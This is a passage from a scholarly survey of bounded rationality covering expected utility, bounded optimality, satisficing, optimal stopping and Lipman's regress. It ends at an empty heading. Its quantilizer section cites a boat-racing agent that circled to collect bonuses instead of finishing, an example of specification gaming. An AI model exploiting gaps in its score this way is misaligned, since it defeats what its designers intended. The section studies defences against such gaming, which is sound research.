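# Definitions of bounded rationality and how far they depend on modelling choices

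## What a definition of bounded rationality leaves to choice

Bounded rationality is the study of choosing well given limits on time, memory, computation or information. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, introduced the term in 1957. In a passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" of theory with the kind of rational behaviour that real organisms can manage, given the information they can get and the computing power they have. The term now covers both theories that describe how people decide and theories of how an agent with limits ought to decide.

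Economists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have all built theories of bounded rationality, and every theory needs details that the subject matter does not settle, such as what kind of machine the agent is, what counts as a step of thought, and how much to penalize each step. These details are modelling choices. If a theorist could just as well have picked a different machine, and would then have reached a different conclusion about which action is rational, the conclusion partly reflects the theorist's pick.

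### Expected utility, and why nothing achieves it

The standard that bounded rationality relaxes is expected-utility maximization. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent prefers it. The agent then weights each utility by the probability that an act leads to that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the act with the highest total:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

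The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and thinks rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

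The formula doesn't account for the time it takes to evaluate it. The statistician Leonard Savage described this difficulty in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of bounded rationality reprints. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. This is because the theory requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent with every logical consequence of what it knows, and the digit follows from things the person already knows. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the resources that thinking uses in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

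Timed chess shows the same problem. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian point out that it is easy to write a program that searches every line of play to the end and picks the best move, but under tournament rules that program loses on time. A perfectly rational player would maximize its expected points under the time limit, and they argue that no program on an ordinary computer does this.

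Small tasks can be just as hard as large ones like chess, as Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Liu's decision maker faces a fixed, finite set of states and actions and receives a signal that may have only two possible values. The decision maker knows exactly what process generates the signal, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Assuming P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm picks the best action for every such process and signal, unless one action is best in every state. The conjecture implies that no fast method can decide whether a logical formula is true on more than half of its inputs. Liu's proof encodes such a formula in the process that generates the signal, so that the best action after the signal reveals whether the formula meets that condition. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often an agent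 would face a process this hard.

### Behaviour, program and machine

The chess case also shows that "what the agent does" can mean several things, which Russell and Subramanian separate. An agent's behaviour maps every history of things it might have perceived to the action it takes at that moment. A program is code that produces behaviour. The machine runs the program one time step at a time, and at many steps the agent may do nothing because the program is still working.

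So a program has no behaviour of its own. Put the exhaustive chess program on an absurdly fast computer and it plays perfectly; on a desktop it forfeits. Each machine can produce only some of the behaviours that one can write down on paper, and Russell and Subramanian call these the feasible ones:

$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f : \text{some program } l \text{ for } M \text{ produces } f \text{ when } M \text{ runs it}\}$$

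Feasibility is a much stronger condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible if the output arrives by the time the agent needs it. Expected-utility maximization picks the best of all conceivable behaviours, which is usually not feasible. Russell and Subramanian instead propose bounded optimality, which ranks only the programs that the machine can run. They call it a "machine-dependent standard of rationality".

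### What the theorist has to fix

The machine is only one modelling choice. A theory of bounded rationality must also specify which resource counts, whether its use is capped or penalised, how large the cap or penalty is, how the problem is presented to the agent, the agent's prior probabilities, and what the agent's performance is compared with.

One modelling choice is which resource to count. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, attach a "complexity" to every program and deliberately leave its meaning open. It can stand for running time, memory, the number of internal states, or how hard the program is to think of. The choice of measure can change how two methods compare. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) uses the example of looking for an item in a list. Checking a thousand sorted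 entries one after another can take a thousand looks, while halving the list each time takes about ten. The two methods therefore differ about a hundredfold when measured by time, but are equal when measured by the uncertainty they remove, since both narrow a thousand candidates down to one.

Halpern and colleagues describe two traditions in game theory, one that puts a price on computation and one that limits it. Ariel Rubinstein set a computation price by charging players for complex strategies. Abraham Neyman charged nothing but set a resource limit on what players could compute, typically by treating each one as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states.

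Formally, a limit on computation differs little from a penalty for it. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who must say whether a number is prime, where a right answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. They model a hard deadline by subtracting nothing from the payoff if the program finishes within 2<sup>20</sup> steps (about a million) and 10 if it does not. A late right answer therefore nets 0, which is less than passing. A resource limit is thus a penalty that starts at a threshold, and the substantive question is whether the steps before that threshold also reduce the payoff.

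How the problem is presented to the agent matters as much. Liu's hard problem becomes easy arithmetic if the decision maker is given the missing table of likelihoods. Even the way we measure a problem's size is a convention. Factoring a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor takes a number of steps proportional to the number itself, but exponential in the number of digits needed to write it. Computer scientists measure size in digits, so they call the method intractable.

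When thinking takes effort, an agent's prior may have to include mathematical impossibilities. In the primality problem, the agent does not know how long its program will run or whether the answer will be right, so Halpern and colleagues give it probabilities over both. Some of the states they include are impossible, such as those in which a composite number is prime. The laws of probability usually require an agent to give such states zero weight, but an agent that cannot do all the mathematics has to give them some, and the theorist must decide how much.

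An agent can be compared with every conceivable behaviour, with the best sequence of computations for the decision at hand, or with every program its machine could run. The statistician I. J. Good seems to have meant the best sequence of computations when he proposed maximizing utility after subtracting what is lost to deliberation. Russell and Subramanian object that finding this sequence may take more computation than the original decision, so an agent could fail this standard too through no fault in its design.

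### Three grades of invariance

A conclusion is invariant under a modelling choice if it stays the same when the choice changes in some stated way. The kind of change matters because no interesting conclusion holds under every change. Three grades of invariance are enough for most purposes.

A conclusion is exactly invariant if it does not change at all. The ranking of acts by expected utility is exactly invariant to the units of utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant never changes the ranking, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days was warmer. But a change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can reverse the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility reruns the umbrella case with utilities of 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 2 for wet. The outcomes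 are in the same order as before, but the walker should now leave the umbrella at home, because taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

A conclusion that is invariant up to a stated slack can shift by a bounded amount when the modelling choices change. This kind of invariance is patterned on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the field's Invariance Thesis as the claim that all reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory. For example, a Turing machine, which moves along a tape one cell at a time, can imitate a modern computer that jumps straight to any memory address in at most about the cube of the original number of steps.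 So if some polynomial-time method solves a problem on one machine, some polynomial-time method also solves it on the other, but a method that finishes within a second on one may take longer on the other. Polynomial slack also ignores very large differences in running time, so a method that takes 2<sup>1000</sup> × n steps on an input of length n still counts as efficient.

Invariance over a range means that the conclusion holds for every value of some parameter between two stated limits, but may not hold outside them. This is often the most useful grade of invariance for an agent with an actual budget, since one can check whether the budget falls inside the range.

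### Four steps of thought

Suppose an agent scores 10 points for a correct decision and none for a wrong one. It can think for one, two, three or four steps before it acts, and its chance of being right is 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.90 respectively. The table shows its expected score with no deduction for thinking and with a deduction for each step.

| Steps | Chance of success | Thought free | Price 0.9 per step | Price 1.2 per step |
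| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The agent should think for three steps if the time penalty is 0.9 per step and for two if it is 1.2. If there is no penalty but a limit of four steps, it should use all four. Russell and Subramanian prove the general rules behind these answers for a simple class of agents. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a constant penalty per unit of time, it is the procedure whose quality minus total time penalty is highest.

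The right amount of thought therefore depends on the modelling choice, though the facts about thinking do not. Each further step of thought improves the chance of success, but by less than the one before: the successive steps add 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. Three steps are therefore best at any price between 0.5 and 1.0, and two at any price between 1.0 and 1.5. A higher price never calls for more thought. Only the ratio of the price to the stakes matters, so measuring both in units a hundred times smaller leaves the best number of steps exactly the same. If one tolerates a slack of 0.2 points, two and three steps are both acceptable at either price in the table.

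Complexity theory ignores a factor of two in running time, which is far too permissive for this problem because that factor changes the answer under both a price and a limit. If the machine runs at half speed, each step of thought takes two units of machine time. At the same price of 0.9 per unit, a step now costs 1.8, and the agent should stop after one. Under a limit of four units, the agent completes two steps instead of four.

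### Why this matters for AI

The example also works in reverse. An observer sees the agent stop after two steps and wants to infer how much it cares about the decision. If the observer assumes a penalty of 1.2 per step, stakes of 10 fit the behaviour. If the observer assumes 0.9, stakes of 10 do not fit, but 7.5 do. Changing only the observer's assumption makes the agent seem to care a quarter less.

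This problem often arises in research on AI systems. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn that assuming perfect maximization risks mistaking a model's reasoning errors for its preferences. A model that looks selfish in a game may be failing to plan far enough ahead. The dependence on convention is even clearer in *Mind the Gap*, where Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorse in the abstract with the values implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. When both sets of questions forced an either-or answer, the rank correlation for one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, was about 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement). It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When they also allowed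 those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. That last drop is weak evidence about values, because the researchers discarded the neutral answers and based the rankings only on those that remained.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues from such difficulties that nobody can measure objectively how far a system pursues a goal, because any score reflects only how well some formal model fits the system. Its cases count against exact invariance. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so random movement and optimal pursuit look identical, and whether the mouse has a goal depends on the formalism. But the argument does not rule out a finding that holds across a stated range of reasonable models, and such a finding would still be useful.

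Judgements of safety have the same weakness, which is clearest in the choice of budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. On a small set of problems from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept improving, so the measured gap between generations also depends on the budget. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens could conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that a user with a larger token budget would find.

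The evaluator also no longer sets the budget alone. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an AI agent continually decides how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding what to do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of compute instead of as a single score, which amounts to asking for invariance over a range of compute budgets. They sometimes found it, as on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where nearly doubling an already large budget of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

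## Satisficing and the aspiration level

Simon proposed that an agent with limited time and knowledge should search only until it finds an option that is good enough. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The owner picks a price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. This price is the owner's aspiration level, and Simon soon named the procedure satisficing. The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an owner who starts too high will eventually sell anyway.

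### The case for good enough

Satisficing can save a great deal of computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of chess, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. When he looked only for a move leading to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. Satisficing also works when an agent has several aims and no rate for trading one against another. Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

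Simon's main argument is about what the agent knows. In an appendix, he derives the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price of a house, then notes that the owner would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers to calculate it. An owner without that information can still start with a high acceptance price and adjust it in response to the offers.

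How well satisficing works depends on the environment. The chess shortcut helps only if the player can recognize a good share of the won positions as won. Simon took up the environment in a 1956 sequel, and Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts its structure among the most important factors in Simon's account. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later developed this idea into ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which the agent uses it. This is the strongest defence of satisficing. It justifies an aspiration level if the level works well in the environment where the agent has to choose, so the level need not be derived from an ideal that the agent cannot compute.

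### What changes the choice

Satisficing is less sensitive than expected-utility maximization to the numbers that represent preferences. In the umbrella example, moving to a second utility scale with the same order of outcomes reversed the advice. Simon's rule for uncertain cases accepts an act only if every outcome it might have is satisfactory. If the walker's aspiration level is "dry with the umbrella", then taking the umbrella passes on both scales, and leaving it fails on both because it might rain. For any strictly increasing function *f*,

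$$U(o)\ge r \iff f(U(o))\ge f(r)$$

so the choice is exactly invariant as long as the level *r* is rescaled along with the utilities. An agent that compares the level with *expected* utility loses this protection. On the first scale the level is 5 and leaving the umbrella scores 4, which fails. On the second the level is 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, which passes.

The choice depends on the aspiration level and the order of search. Suppose an owner will receive two offers, one of $16,000 and one of $25,000. An owner with a level of $15,000 takes whichever arrives first, while an owner with a level of $20,000 gets $25,000 in either order. Search order also matters in practice. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People chose well among the items they had seen, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased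 their choices.

Satisficing is also hard to test if the order of search is unknown. Any record of choices fits the theory if one supposes that every option was acceptable and that the person looked at the chosen one first. Caplin, Dean and Martin point out in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) that ordinary choice data can test the theory only if one assumes that the order never changes.

### Deriving the level from the price of looking

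An obvious reply to Simon is to calculate the best level. Suppose each look at a new option costs *c*, the values of the options are independent draws from a known distribution *F*, and the agent can always go back to the best option so far. If that option is worth *r*, another look helps only when it turns up something better. The best level is the one at which the expected gain from another look equals its cost:

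$$c=\int_r^{\infty}(x-r)\,dF(x)$$

The agent should keep looking while the best value so far is below this level, and stop once it reaches or exceeds it. The agent only needs to consider one look at a time. The best value so far never falls, so if the next look isn't worthwhile now, no later look will be either.

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − *r*)²/2, which gives

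$$r=1-\sqrt{2c}$$

A cost of 0.02 therefore gives a level of 0.8, and a cost of 0.08 gives 0.6. The agent needs 1/(1 − *r*) looks on average, or 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The table shows the average value of the accepted option minus the total cost of looking, for an agent with an unlimited supply of options.

| Aspiration level | Net result at 0.02 per look | Net result at 0.08 per look |
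| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

At the best level, the net result equals the level. The same holds in Simon's appendix, where the best acceptance price equals what the owner can expect from refusing today and continuing optimally. The exact level matters little when each look takes little off the result, since any level from 0.6 to 0.9 comes within 0.05 of the best result. But setting the level too high greatly reduces the net result when each look takes off a lot.

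Instead of assuming an aspiration level, the derivation assumes a search cost and a distribution of option values. Suppose good options are scarcer, so that the chance of an option being worth more than *x* is (1 − *x*)² instead of 1 − *x*. The expected gain becomes (1 − *r*)³/3, and the best level at a cost of 0.02 drops from 0.8 to about 0.61. This lowers the level about as much as quadrupling the cost did.

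Simon's adjustable level partly solves this problem. Suppose that, over many choices, an agent raises its level by four small steps after each acceptable option and lowers it by one after each unacceptable option. The level settles where one option in five is acceptable. With evenly spread values this is 0.8, the best level for a cost of 0.02 per look. With scarce good options it is about 0.55, and the agent nets 0.60, close to the best possible 0.61. An agent that stuck to 0.8 would need 25 looks on average and net only 0.37. The adjusting agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments without learning the distribution, as Gigerenzer's view predicts.

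But the four-to-one ratio suits only a search cost of about 0.02 per look. If each look costs 0.08 and values are evenly spread, the level still settles at 0.8, and the agent nets 0.50 instead of the possible 0.60. Choosing the step sizes therefore amounts to assuming a search cost. Simon left those sizes open and called his principle of adjustment "vague". He also noted that some agents respond to failure by widening their search instead of lowering their level, and that neither response can be called more rational unless the search costs are known.

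### What people do

Caplin and colleagues designed an experiment in which the best option was unambiguous but took effort to find. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time. The failure rate ranged from 7% on short lists of simple sums to 65% on long lists of complex ones.

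Another version, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, made the search visible. Students could change their selection at any time, but only the option selected at a random moment within two minutes counted, and they learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best option found so far selected. Of the 76 students, 68 switched to more valuable options more consistently than random switching would explain. The researchers used these 68 students' choices to estimate the level at which they stopped searching each kind of list.

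| Options in the list | Level with three operations | Level with seven operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly described whether students stopped or continued in about 86% of cases for simple sums and 78% for complex ones, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good fit, given that the estimates assign every student the same level for a given kind of list. A rival theory, in which students examine every option but make arithmetic mistakes, did worse. It predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time on the longest lists of complex sums, but they missed it 81% of the time.

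There is therefore strong evidence that people satisfice, but much weaker evidence that they do so at the *optimal* level. Harder sums lowered students' aspiration level, as the formula predicts when options take more effort to evaluate. But the level rose sharply with the length of the list, which should make no difference according to the formula. In the random-moment version, students should also have lowered their level as time passed, because further search was less and less likely to affect their pay, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that they did.

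The effect of list length would badly mislead an observer who assumed optimal stopping. In the ordinary version, the level for simple sums rose from $10.05 on lists of 10 to $16.38 on lists of 40. Given the experiment's distribution of values, the formula converts these levels into costs of about 32 cents and 6 cents per look, although the sums were no easier on the longer lists. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have followed a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people often do not know what is on offer and searching more of a long list helps them find out.

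### Whether lower aims make a problem easy

A single searcher with a lower aspiration level examines fewer options. But accepting slightly less than the best possible value does little to make a problem easier to solve. If an agent could quickly tell, for every *r*, whether some plan is worth at least *r*, it could find the value of the best plan by repeatedly halving the range in which that value must lie.

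When many agents interact, deciding whether they can all meet even a very low threshold can be as hard as deciding whether they can all meet the highest one. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player has a fixed number of actions. In a pure Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. The paper's weaker condition is that no player chooses an action strictly worse than all of that player's alternatives. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is still NP-complete, as it is for pure Nash equilibrium, so no fast algorithm works for every game unless P = NP.

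Their proof builds a game from a logical formula, with the players' actions representing a proposed solution. The payoffs are set so that if the proposal is wrong, at least one player in every group is playing a worst reply, meaning that any other action would give that player a higher payoff. Only a correct solution leaves no player playing a worst reply, so finding such an outcome amounts to solving the formula.

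The difficulty comes from requiring every player to choose a good enough action. Ahunbay and colleagues also consider outcomes in which at least a fraction α of players choose from the top fraction β of their actions. Finding such an outcome is easy when α is at most β and NP-hard when α is larger. If each player has ten actions, random play quickly produces an outcome in which 90% of players avoid their worst action, but no known fast method guarantees more than 90% whenever that is possible. If players must choose their best reply instead, the threshold is 10%.

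The difficulty also depends on the game's structure. If each player has 28 actions and is affected by at most three others, there is always an outcome in which no player chooses a worst reply, and a randomized method finds it quickly. Deciding whether such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium is still NP-complete. The hardness results concern the worst case, so typical games may be easier. But they show that limited agents may be unable to find a "good enough" outcome, even when each could easily avoid its own worst action if the others' actions were fixed.

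### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers have a different reason for avoiding maximization. The score that designers set for an AI system to maximize usually omits something they care about, and the action with the highest score may exploit the omission. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a system trained on a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect the same bonus instead of finishing the race. An aspiration level offers little protection, because an action that exploits the omission also meets the level.

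Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer form of satisficing. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. At *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it tends toward picking the highest-scoring action the person might take.

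A satisficer that draws options at random from the base distribution and accepts the first one in the top tenth behaves exactly like a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Because it draws at random, its behaviour does not depend on a fixed order of search. Because its aspiration level is set by rank, its behaviour also stays the same under any order-preserving change to the scores, with no need to rescale the level.

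The safety guarantee holds because a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If actions from the base distribution have an average hidden cost of *k*, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most *k*/*q*, or 10*k* when *q* = 0.1. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden cost achieves a higher expected score.

The best *q* depends on *k*. Suppose that scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score of the top fraction *q* is then 1 − *q*/2, so the guaranteed result is

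$$1-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{k}{q}$$

which is highest at *q* = √(2*k*). This is the stopping formula again, with the hidden cost in place of the cost of a look and *q* in place of 1 − *r*. A hidden cost of 0.02 calls for the top 20% of actions, and a cost of 0.08 for the top 40%. To set *q* well, designers therefore have to estimate the very harm that they failed to write into the score.

They also have to make assumptions about the kind of harm. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part of an action's value can be very bad but only moderately good. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, either imitation or plain maximization gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

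The base distribution matters even more. Suppose it consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and the plan with the highest score is secretly harmful. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks the harmful plan one time in a hundred. Now suppose the designers split that plan into 100 trivial variants and list each one separately. The top tenth of the new list has about 110 entries, 100 of them harmful, so the quantilizer picks a harmful plan about nine times in ten. The guarantee holds in both cases, because the new base distribution already gives harmful plans a 9% chance, but the designers changed only how they wrote the list. A base distribution estimated from human behaviour is less exposed to this problem, because how often people do something does not depend on how someone else lists their options.

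Designers must also settle what counts as one decision. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses separately at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution. If it chooses the whole sequence at once, the factor is at most ten.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. The quantilizers beat a pure maximizer on the true objective in all three. In Hopper, where the flawed score rewarded a simulated walker for leaning forward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, even though Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee did not strictly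 apply to the trained systems, because they learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer.

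## The best program for a given machine

A satisficer and a quantilizer each follow a fixed procedure with one adjustable number. Russell and Subramanian complain that researchers worked out the best aspiration level for certain problems but never let the design of the agent vary. Their own standard, bounded optimality, fixes the machine and lets everything about the program vary. Eric Horvitz had used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian gave it a precise definition.

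Let *M* be a machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* the set of programs it can run, and *U(l, E)* the utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. If *p(E)* is the probability of each environment, a bounded-optimal program is one with the highest average utility:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\underset{l\in L_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,U(l,E)$$

A machine with finite memory always has a best program. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) points out that such a machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. At least one of them would score best at tournament chess, but nobody knows which.

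For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian could find the best program. One of their examples is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable moment. The program is a sequence of neural networks, where slower networks read more accurately. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. An existing sorter used a single network. In simulation, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the arrival rate that suited both, on the same hardware. Because it ran a quick network first, the machine rejected fewer letters when the next one came early.

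### Why programs and not single decisions

I. J. Good proposed type II rationality, which means maximizing expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". He called ordinary expected-utility maximization type I. Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality as a standard that applies to each decision separately. On this reading, a type II rational chess player would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before its time runs out.

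Finding the right positions to examine can be harder than choosing a move, so any actual program will sometimes examine the wrong ones. The program's record over many games can justify this, though nothing about the single decision can. A rule such as "look further ahead after every capture" may waste time in one position but still help the program win more games overall.

Savage's bet on a digit of π shows that bounded optimality needs many cases too. If the only possible bet were on one particular digit, the best program would print that digit without calculating anything. If the bet could be on any of a billion digits, more than the machine can store, the program has to calculate, guess or decline. Russell and Subramanian accept that their standard coincides with type II rationality when the designer considers only one decision in one situation.

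### Deciding how long to decide

Taking account of the resources used in deliberation leads to a regress. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, takes the clearest statement of this regress from the economist John Conlisk. Let *P* be a decision problem and *F(P)* the problem of solving *P* while taking account of the resources used to solve it. Solving *F(P)* also uses resources, so the agent should apparently solve *F(F(P))* instead, and so on without end. Stopping after one step looks arbitrary, because *F(P)* is often harder than *P*.

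Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that the regress of deciding how to decide can end. Suppose an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows this rule but not the value of the prize, so Lipman treats the value as uncertain. The agent then has new options, such as testing the number on a computer. It may not know how long the test would take, which adds further options, such as reading a book about algorithms. The regress ends if there is a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in that set.

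Adding levels one at a time generally doesn't produce such a set, because a procedure that performs one computation from level one, then one from level two, and so on belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels into the infinite ordinals of set theory. He proves that the process eventually closes if there is a cap, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. The theorist, not the agent, goes through these levels. Once the process closes, the theorist need only assume that the agent picks the option it perceives as best.

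Savage worried that a theory with costly thinking might be paradoxical, and the proof shows that such a theory can be consistent. But it doesn't show how to construct the set of options, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, so it doesn't explain how they may depend on the way the problem is presented. Lipman imagines a game in which a player has 45,000 strategies, listed in rows, and one of them is better than the strategy in row 1 whatever the opponent does. The player will probably notice this if the better strategy is in row 2, but may miss it if it is in row 20,000. The order of the rows can therefore change what the player does, even though it makes no mathematical difference to the game.

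Weatherson has a simpler answer. A shopper who wants a can of chickpeas does well to take a nearby can that looks undamaged, because comparing all the cans would take more effort than it could save. To be rational, the shopper needs habits that match the best solution to *F(P)*, but he doesn't need to work out that they are the best. Every theory of rationality must let an agent follow some rules without first calculating whether to follow them.

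Weatherson also explains why *F(P)* is a reasonable place to stop. Ordinary decision theory allows for an agent's lack of information, and a similar regress could start there, since the agent may also lack information about how best to act on limited information. Decision theorists don't normally accept this as an objection, and say that the agent should maximize expected utility given what it knows, whether or not it can tell that it is doing so. An agent's lack of computing power should be treated the same way.

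This is a good defence of *F(P)* as a standard for judging agents, but it gives little help to an agent deciding how long to think. Bounded optimality leaves that decision to a designer, who can spend a year choosing a program that then makes each decision in a second, without that year counting against the agent.

### The machine as a fact about the agent

The best program for a phone may be a poor choice for a data centre, so this definition of rationality doesn't apply to every agent in the same way. But a theorist doesn't choose which machine an agent runs on, any more than which opponents it faces, and an engineer can measure the machine's speed and memory. Letting rationality depend on what the agent can compute is no more arbitrary than letting the right action depend on what the agent knows, which expected-utility theory already does and few people consider arbitrary.

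This is the strongest argument for bounded optimality, and it succeeds whenever the line between the machine and the program is clear. For the mail sorter, the result depends on where that line falls. If the restriction to one network is part of the machine, the best single network is bounded-optimal, but if it is only a feature of the program, the same sorter performs about 7% below what its hardware allows. Russell and Subramanian justify optimizing programs on the grounds that designers control them, which suggests that whatever the designer can change belongs to the program and the rest belongs to the machine. Two designers who can change different parts of the same device could then correctly disagree about whether it is bounded-optimal.

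### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. A program no longer counts as optimal if someone finds another that is slightly faster, even if both work in the same way. Computer scientists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors. For example, they count a sorting method that takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* items as an advance over one that takes *n*², but they don't count a change that makes each step twice as fast.

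Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let *V\*(l, M, n)* be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be the same machine made *k* times faster. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal on *M* if there are constants *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program *l′* and every *n* greater than *n*<sub>0</sub>,

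$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n)$$

A designer who chose this program could match any rival in hard enough environments by buying a machine *k* times faster, where *k* is the same for every rival. An average-case version uses expected value instead of the lowest value and has no minimum complexity.

The definition gives the program a machine *k* times faster, rather than *k* times as long to run. The two are equivalent in ordinary complexity theory, but many agents decide for themselves when to stop thinking, and their environments keep changing while they think. For example, a faster processor would have helped a chess program that lost on time, but an extra minute after the loss is no use to it.

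The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case. Suppose a program earns nothing for a wrong answer, and for a correct one earns *u(T)*, where *T* is the running time and *u* is positive and falls as *T* rises. Let *T<sub>l</sub>(n)* be the longest that a correct program *l* takes on any input of size *n*. A machine *k* times faster divides this time by *k*, so the condition for asymptotic bounded optimality becomes

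$$u\!\left(\frac{T_l(n)}{k}\right)\ge u\big(T_{l'}(n)\big)$$

Since *u* falls as running time rises, this is the same as

$$T_l(n)\le k\,T_{l'}(n)$$

This is the standard definition of an optimal algorithm, under which no other correct algorithm is faster by more than a constant factor on large inputs. A sorting program that takes *n*² steps is not optimal, because another takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Even on a machine 1,000 times faster, the *n*² program is slower once the list exceeds about 14,000 items, and a larger *k* only raises that threshold.

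The constant *k* covers faster versions of the same machine, but not a move to a different kind of computer, where the slowdown can grow with problem size (the polynomial overhead of complexity theory).

### One program for every deadline

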